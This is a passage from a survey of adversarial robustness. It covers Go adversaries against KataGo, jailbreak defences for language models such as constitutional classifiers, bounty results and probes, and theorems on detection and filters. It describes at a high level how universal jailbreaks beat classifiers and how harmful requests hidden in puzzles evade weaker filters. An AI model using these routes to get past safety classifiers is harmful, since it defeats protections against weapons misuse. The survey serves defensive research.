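The vision transformer program lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original cyclic adversary, which it had never played before. This makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program then plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

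These experiments were a better test of whether a narrow task is easy to defend than of whether knowledge of the task helps. Two of the three defences, repeated adversarial training and a change of network, are general methods. The third, hand-written positions, used expert knowledge, but mostly of one attack, so it was closer to attack-specific tuning. None of the three added a hand-written routine for checking whether a ring of stones can survive. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, says that a manual patch of this kind removed an earlier weakness called the pass exploit.

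### Later work on Go

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. They compared it with a purely convolutional network in 720 games against the existing cyclic adversary, all starting from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the combined one. This is a large improvement, but nobody trained a new adversary against the combined network. The earlier defence based on hand-written positions had also looked effective until a new adversary was trained against it.

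Tseng's group proposed training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in a different two-player game. The methods generally made programs harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a new opponent still learned to beat every program more than half the time.

KataGo has changed a great deal since 2024. Its public training run has now produced more than 106 million games and began using transformer networks for self-play in August 2026. The developers report that these networks are stronger and more efficient. But their ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so the ratings could miss a weakness that all the networks share. Training a new adversary against them would be a better way to look for one.

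### Forbidding a single topic

Developers train language models to refuse many kinds of harmful request, so the same network both answers questions and decides which ones to refuse. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it seems harmful. Developers can train it for one subject, such as chemical weapons, and update it without retraining the main model. It corresponds to a detector in image recognition. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

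In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether defending a language model is easy when only one topic, help with making a bomb, is forbidden. An answer counted as a failure only if it gave practical details that went beyond Wikipedia and were sufficient to build a lethal device. People judged the answers because an automatic judge could also have been used as the safeguard, and that safeguard would have been perfect by definition.

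The attackers knew the instructions given to every model and classifier and could see the probabilities of likely next words, but didn't have the weights. The tests covered several kinds of manual and automated attacks.

Wang's group rated classifiers by the share of ordinary requests they would refuse if the threshold were low enough to stop every successful jailbreak, and considered a classifier broken if that share exceeded 5%. For example, if a classifier gave one successful jailbreak a harm score of only 0.02, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.02, and the classifier would then refuse every harmless request that scored at least as high.

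Every defence failed against at least one kind of attack:

- On each of seven leading models with standard refusal training, some attack worked in 20% to 100% of attempts.
- Three versions of an older model, trained further to refuse known jailbreaks, stopped all the existing ones in the test. But some other attack worked at least half the time on each version.
- For five existing classifiers, stopping every successful jailbreak would have meant refusing between 37% and 100% of ordinary requests.

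Their own classifier, which examined each request and answer together, did better. It stopped four kinds of attack while refusing only 0.12% of ordinary requests. It failed once against a fifth kind, a collection of 321 existing jailbreaks. That one jailbreak worked consistently, so anyone who found it could reuse it, even though the classifier's average was excellent. Attempts to fix the classifier either made it less useful or didn't make it more robust overall.

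The study shows that a narrow topic isn't enough to make defence easy. It can't show how much narrowness helps, because it didn't test the same defences on a broad set of forbidden topics. The models it tested are also several generations old.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set a more limited goal. They wanted to stop people without expertise from using a language model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argued that such a person would need detailed, reliable help with many separate steps. The defence therefore had to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in the domain, but it could still be useful if it occasionally let through a harmful answer.

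The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring or purifying certain chemicals. A language model uses the list to write harmless and harmful requests and answers. Developers add translations, paraphrases and automatically generated attacks, then train one classifier on requests and another on answers. If a new threat appears, they can revise the list and generate new training data.

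The second classifier has to judge an answer before the model has finished writing it. Its training minimises

λ · (loss for predicting the next word) + sum over all beginnings of the answer of (loss for predicting the whole answer's label)

where λ sets the weight of ordinary language modelling. In a harmful answer of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the classifier therefore learns from 500 beginnings. In use, it stops the answer as soon as its score passes a threshold.

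To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an automatic grader compared the detail in those answers with the detail in an unrestricted model's answers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with at least half the unrestricted model's detail, and nobody got more than six with similar detail.

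That early version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers for chemical weapons and tested them automatically on jailbreaks held out from training. The model refused over 95% of these with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The strongest evidence from human attackers therefore comes from the early version, not the one with the acceptable refusal rate.

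### The second generation

Later tests found weaknesses in the first generation of constitutional classifiers. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then retested a version of the first system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Paid attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions in the new test with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

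Cunningham's group responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with the request that produced it. This increased the computation the safeguards needed by about half, so the group added a small classifier that checks all traffic and passes only about 10% to the larger one.

The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

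| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 |

These counts are too small for precise comparisons. At the first generation's rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The rewards and questions also changed for the two-stage test. No attack in that test produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

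The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it calculates a weighted sum of activations that the language model has already produced. A second probe and a separate classifier then check anything the first probe flags. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, the final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and again no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

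It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. If the retested first-generation system cost about as much as the original, the safeguards now add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. The two-stage version had refused less traffic, 0.036% according to the conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so the probes mainly lowered the cost.

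This is stronger evidence for narrow safeguards than Wang's experiment provided. Some of the difference may come from the easier goal, since a single successful question counted against a defence in Wang's test. All the results for the new system also come from its developer.

### What replaces the perturbation budget

As with the image detectors, the success of these defences against known attacks predicts little about how they will perform against new ones. But the test results are hard to compare directly with those for images. Researchers have not agreed on a perturbation budget for games or requests, so the Go and language-model studies measure the computing, hours or queries that an attack requires. Unlike a distance between images, these amounts fall when attackers get better tools.

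Damage to the model's answers might partly substitute for a budget. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the first-generation classifiers. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other reduced it to 49%. A jailbreak that makes the answers unreliable is less useful to someone who can't check them. But the damage varied considerably between the two attacks, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that do less.

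Human attackers also make results harder to reproduce. Other researchers can rerun a gradient attack on an image detector with more steps or a better loss, but the result of a bounty depends on who takes part, what they earn and when they give up. The participants submitted queries, which gave them far less information than a white-box attacker has, though people can invent strategies that no existing search procedure would try.

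Finally, the operator of a deployed system can update it. Researchers who test image detectors with adaptive attacks assume a fixed defence, whereas Anthropic can add a new jailbreak to its training data and suspend the account that used it. Updates work best if the operator notices attacks quickly and attackers need a long time to find new ones. KataGo's developer added positions from two new adversaries to its training in February 2024, but Tseng's group still trained another that beat the May 2024 version. An update also can't withdraw dangerous instructions that a model has already given, whereas a lost game of Go does no harm. Nor can the operator update copies it doesn't control, and anyone with a model's weights can run it without the classifier.

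## What can be proved about detection and universal defence

An attack on a defence may fail only because the attack is weak, but a proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow. The theorems in this area concern either detectors and classifiers in general or tasks that researchers invented for the proofs. None shows that a detector exists for a particular real task, or how to find one.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

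*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust at ε/2. The option to decline to answer therefore makes detection easier than classification by less than one might expect.

A detector is robust at ε on an input x if it labels x itself correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within ε of x. To classify a possibly altered input x′, the new classifier works as follows:

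1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector accepts x′, return its label.
2. If it rejects x′, search for any input within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To prove this, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The detector accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x′, so there is at least one accepted input for the search to find. The search may return a different accepted input z, but z is at most ε/2 from x′, and x′ is at most ε/2 from x, so z is at most ε from x. Within that distance of x, the detector accepts only inputs that it labels correctly, so the label of z is correct.

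Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The classifier may be impossible to run, so the theorem doesn't give engineers a practical one. If ε is 8 grey levels, the search covers changes of up to 4 grey levels in each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. When the detector is a deep network, no known shortcut reliably finds a candidate that the detector accepts.

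The proof works for any model and any data, provided that the measure of distance is a metric. A metric obeys the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to add the two halves. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey this inequality. A metric is also symmetric, so the theorem does not cover attackers who can only add features. A separate proof covers monotonic malware detectors against such attackers.

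Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepted an altered input with the wrong label at distance ε from x. Under the usual norms, there is always a point halfway between the two. That point would also have the wrong label, which contradicts the classifier's robustness because the point is only ε/2 from x. The drawback is that the detector also rejects normal inputs on which the classifier is not robust.

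Results for defences with guarantees fit the factor of two closely. The best guaranteed accuracy that Tramèr found for a CIFAR-10 classifier was 39% at 4 grey levels, while a detector guaranteed 37% at 8. The classifier figure at 8 grey levels was 33%, and the detector figure at 16 was 32%.

### What published detectors would imply

The theorem can serve as a check on a detector's reported results. Tramèr estimated each detector's robust accuracy, counting rejected attacks as successes, as at least

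1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

He then compared the estimate with the best known classifier at half the budget. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

One example is a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, which was probably tested with a weak adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 20% of normal images and missed at most 19% of attacks, and its classifier had an error rate of 5%. These add up to 44%, so the combined system's robust accuracy would be at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4.0, while the best classifier's was only 10% at 2.0. On MNIST, the attack's budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore have replaced many digits with real images of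 other digits, yet the detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks.

The table gives this and other examples. Roth and colleagues' detector, from 2019, is one of the two that would not imply a breakthrough.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half that budget | Best classifier at half that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
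| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The comparison uses classifiers from 2021 or earlier, but newer ones still fall short of the robustness that some detection results imply. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The Mahalanobis detector's results would imply 81% at 10/255, which is a harder test because the perturbations are larger.

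An implausible figure does not strictly disprove a detector's claim, because the implied classifier may be too slow to run, and slow robust classifiers may be easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether they are, but thinks it unlikely. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power, and his construction uses no more data than the detector did.

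The figures are also based on the assumption that results against a few fixed attacks hold for every attack, which some designers, including Ma's group, never claimed. The check therefore gives reason to doubt that those results are evidence of security, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measurements themselves. It is consistent with what happened when outsiders, such as Carlini and Wagner in 2017, attacked some of these detectors.

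More modest results pass the check. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught 43% of successful adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels, with a false positive rate of about 5%. By Tramèr's formula, that would imply a classifier with at most 38% accuracy at 4 grey levels, below the roughly 79% that adversarial training had already reached by 2021. The verifier's figures therefore don't require a breakthrough, though passing the check doesn't prove them right.

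Some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors at twice the distance, including Tramèr and Boneh's trade-off between robustness to different types of change. (One example in the paper has half the distance, but the theorem gives twice.) Limits that come from a lack of computing power do not carry over, because the classifier that a detector implies may need an unlimited amount.

The theorem supports neither side of the dispute, because it applies equally to a detector built on domain knowledge if the attacker has the same kind of budget. But it weakens one reason for preferring detectors, which was that robust classification had proved too hard.

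### When the data leave no room for robustness

Whether a robust classifier can exist depends on how a task's inputs are distributed. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) gives a well-known argument for pessimism. It relies on concentration of measure, the fact that most points in a high-dimensional space lie close to any boundary that divides the space into large parts.

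Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a ball of radius 1, and a classifier labels one half "cat" and the other half "dog". In three dimensions, about 5% of the surface lies within 0.047 of the equator, but in 3,072 dimensions about 99% does. This is because a point's height above the equator is one of its 3,072 coordinates, and since their squares add up to 1, each is typically about 0.018.

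Two random points on this surface are about 1.41 apart, so an attacker could change almost any answer by moving the input a thirtieth of that distance. Better training would not help, because any other way of dividing the surface into halves leaves at least as many points close to the boundary as the equator does. Tramèr's theorem implies that an accurate detector could protect hardly any of these inputs against changes twice as large.

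The argument assumes that no class is packed too tightly. The theorem's upper limit on the share of a class's inputs that are safe is proportional to the class's highest density, relative to an even spread over the surface. If all cat images occupied a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ fraction of the surface, that density would be at least 10¹⁰⁰, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until the attacker could move an input by nearly 0.4.

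Natural images are probably packed tightly, because the theorem applies to any way of dividing up the inputs, including the way people do it, and tiny pixel changes rarely alter what people see. Tramèr likewise treats human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist. If the theorem's assumption held for some real task, the theorem would count against every defence for that task, whether general or specific.

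### When the data leave enough room

Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal replied to the pessimistic argument in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They proved that a robust classifier exists if nearly all of each class lies in a small region and the regions are far enough apart.

Robustness can be proved in a simple case, with an argument similar to the guarantee for a one-nearest-neighbour search. If the cat and dog regions are more than 2ε apart and a classifier assigns every input to the nearer region, moving a cat by at most ε can't bring it closer to the dog region than to the cat region. This holds for regions of any shape in any number of dimensions. Small regions don't guarantee robustness, because two of them could lie side by side.

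*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in real datasets. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in the L-infinity norm, well above the 0.062 needed to protect both images at the usual budget of 0.031. On MNIST, the smallest gap was about 0.74, which exceeds the 0.6 needed even at a budget of 0.3.

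A classifier with perfect robust accuracy therefore exists for those images. But a rule that memorised every training image and the images close to it would also have perfect robust accuracy on them, and could still mislabel most new photographs. Learning a robust rule that works on new images remains an unsolved problem.

These results are somewhat encouraging for general-purpose defences, since the spacing of ordinary photographs does not rule out a robust classifier. They also suggest that some tasks are easier to defend than others, with either kind of defence, because the gap between classes can differ between tasks.

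### Intrinsic dimensionality and vulnerability

In 2017, Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues studied classifiers that give an input the label of its nearest neighbour. An attacker can fool such a classifier by choosing a more distant neighbour from the wrong class and moving the input until that neighbour is the nearest. Amsaleg and colleagues proved that, on average, the change needed shrinks towards zero as the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around the input rises.

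A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose an input's 100th neighbour is at distance 1 and belongs to the wrong class. If the LID is m and the number of neighbours follows a power law, the nearest neighbour is at a distance of about

r = (1/100)^(1/m)

The attacker moves the input straight towards the 100th neighbour. If the nearest neighbour lies at right angles to this movement, the two neighbours are equally close to the input after a move of (1 − r²)/2.

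| LID | Distance to nearest neighbour | Move needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

With a high LID, all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, so a small move is enough to change their order.

This theorem concerns the LID of a normal input before an attack, whereas the LID detector measures LID after the attack, so the theorem does not justify the detector. Data with a high LID could be easy to attack even if the adversarial examples had the same LID as the inputs they came from. In addition, the proof is for nearest-neighbour classifiers, not deep networks. Like the results on class separation, the theorem suggests only that some tasks are harder to defend than others.

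### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, limit attackers by computing power rather than distance. The attacker may submit batches of any inputs, but the defender may inspect each batch and raise an alarm if it doesn't look like ordinary data.

Let e be the error rate allowed on ordinary inputs, for instance 1%. The theorem concerns three things that may exist for a task:

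- A *watermark* is a hidden weakness that an owner plants in an accurate model in order to recognise stolen copies. The owner sends inputs that trigger it but look ordinary. A thief with limited computing power gets more than 2e of them wrong, while someone with the owner's resources could train an independent model and get at most 2e wrong.
- A *defence* trains an accurate model, lets the attacker study it in full, and then checks the attacker's batch. Either the model gets at most 7e of the batch wrong or the defence raises an alarm, and it rarely does so for ordinary batches.
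- A *transferable attack* produces a batch without seeing the defender's model. Every defender within the stated budget gets more than 2e of it wrong, and none can tell it from ordinary data.

Głuch and colleagues proved that at least one of the three exists for every classification task learnable with a given amount of computation, S. A "defence" in this sense is a detector for batches, and a defender with about S units of computation is guaranteed protection only against attackers with somewhat fewer than √S. Ignoring constants, a defender using a trillion steps would stop attackers limited to fewer than a million.

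The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner who plants a weakness and a thief who tries to remove it. Each has a finite set of strategies, so the game has an equilibrium. If the thief does well at equilibrium, a defender can use the thief's strategy to answer each batch of inputs a second time, and raise an alarm if these answers often differ from the model's. If the thief does badly, there is either a watermark or a transferable attack.

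The proof does not show which of the three a given task has, and it gives no feasible way to find the equilibrium. Głuch and colleagues suggest that a defender who uses the square of the attacker's computation and still fails has evidence that a transferable attack exists. That evidence would be weak in practice, since the defender may have missed a defence that exists.

They also constructed a task with a transferable attack. Half of its inputs are points on a circle, which a line through the centre divides into two classes. The other half are similar points encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point close to it, and encrypts that point. The defender cannot tell this point from any other encrypted point, so the defender does not flag it.

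When e is 1%, the attacker picks points from a zone that makes up about 1% of the circle. A defender within the stated budget still misplaces the line by about 0.1% of the circle, so it misclassifies about a tenth of the points in that zone. Half of the attacker's inputs are unencrypted and harmless, which lowers the error rate to about 5%, still above the 2% limit. The attacker needs less computation than the defender.

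This example doesn't quite fit the theorem, because an encrypted answer can take many valid forms and the theorem covers tasks with one right label per input. Głuch and colleagues also proved that any task with a transferable attack contains two very different kinds of data that no one within the budget can tell apart. Cryptographers use such pairs as building blocks, so a transferable attack in this strict sense requires a computationally complex task.

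Their most encouraging theorem concerns simple tasks, where the true labels follow a rule from a set with a limited VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a set can label in every possible way, and it is 2 for lines through the centre of a circle. For these tasks, a defence of manageable size exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. One method covers all of them, which supports the case for general-purpose defences. But nobody has found a set with a small VC dimension that includes a rule for labelling photographs correctly. Knowing that a particular task has such a set would be domain knowledge, so a task-specific designer could use the theorem too.

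### Detecting an attack or repairing the answer

A follow-up paper, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), compares detection, which means flagging an attack, with mitigation, which means answering correctly despite it. A detector can only flag a batch or let the model's answers stand, while a mitigator may replace them with better ones.

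For classification, a defence by detection provably exists whenever a defence by mitigation does, and vice versa. A detector can run the mitigator and compare its answers with the model's. With an error rate of 1% on ordinary data, each is typically wrong on at most 2% of a batch, so they disagree on at most 4%, and the detector flags any batch where they disagree on more. If an attack made the model wrong on over 7% of a batch without being flagged, the mitigator would be wrong on over 3%, which its guarantee makes very unlikely.

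Unlike Tramèr's reduction, this conversion is fast and needs no limit on how far an attacker may change an input. It assumes that whoever trains the model is honest and that each input has only one right answer. Two good language models can answer the same prompt differently, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an attack.

For tasks with many right answers, detection can be impossible even when mitigation works. Gluch and Goldwasser built a task whose questions have levels of difficulty. A valid answer to a question at level k is also a question, at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to about level K. An attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each answer back to the model until the model fails. If K is 10,000, this takes at most a few hundred rounds. The attacker then encrypts the question that caused the failure, so no detector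 can tell it from an ordinary one.

A mitigator can still answer the question. After receiving it, the mitigator draws roughly √K new examples, about 100 here, and uses them to answer slightly harder questions than the model could. The attacker never sees this improved version, so it can't devise questions that are too hard for it. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools are secure: a form of fully homomorphic encryption, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and digital signatures that nobody can forge. Gluch and Goldwasser stress that the repair needs far fewer examples than the original training.

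The same task shows that a task with an attack need not have a transferable one. An attack works on every model trained on K examples, but no attack works on models trained on slightly more, about K + √K. At those budgets, the task has neither a defence by detection nor a transferable attack. This result depends on the exact budgets, because the attack does transfer if all the models are trained on K examples.

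These results suggest that, for a system that writes answers, using extra resources to improve the answer may be a more effective safeguard than trying to recognise attacks. However, the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that real prompts have the same structure. The results also do not show that task-specific knowledge helps.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

In 2025, Sarah Ball and colleagues, including Gluch and Goldwasser, applied similar methods to language-model filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They proved that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can work, because an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones but the model can still interpret.

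The argument relies on the filter having less computing power than the model. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of work to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that nobody can solve them much faster than intended. Ball and colleagues also identified a setting in which no efficient filter can judge the model's answers.

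The theorem about prompts applies to both general and topic-specific filters, since a filter that looks only for requests about chemical weapons can't read a request locked in a puzzle either. But it concerns models that will solve the puzzle and then comply. If ordinary users rarely send prompts that look like puzzles, an operator could refuse all such prompts. The theorem also covers only filters outside the model. The linear probes in Anthropic's latest safeguards read the model's own activations, so they might detect the request once the model has decoded it. The theorem leaves open whether this would work.
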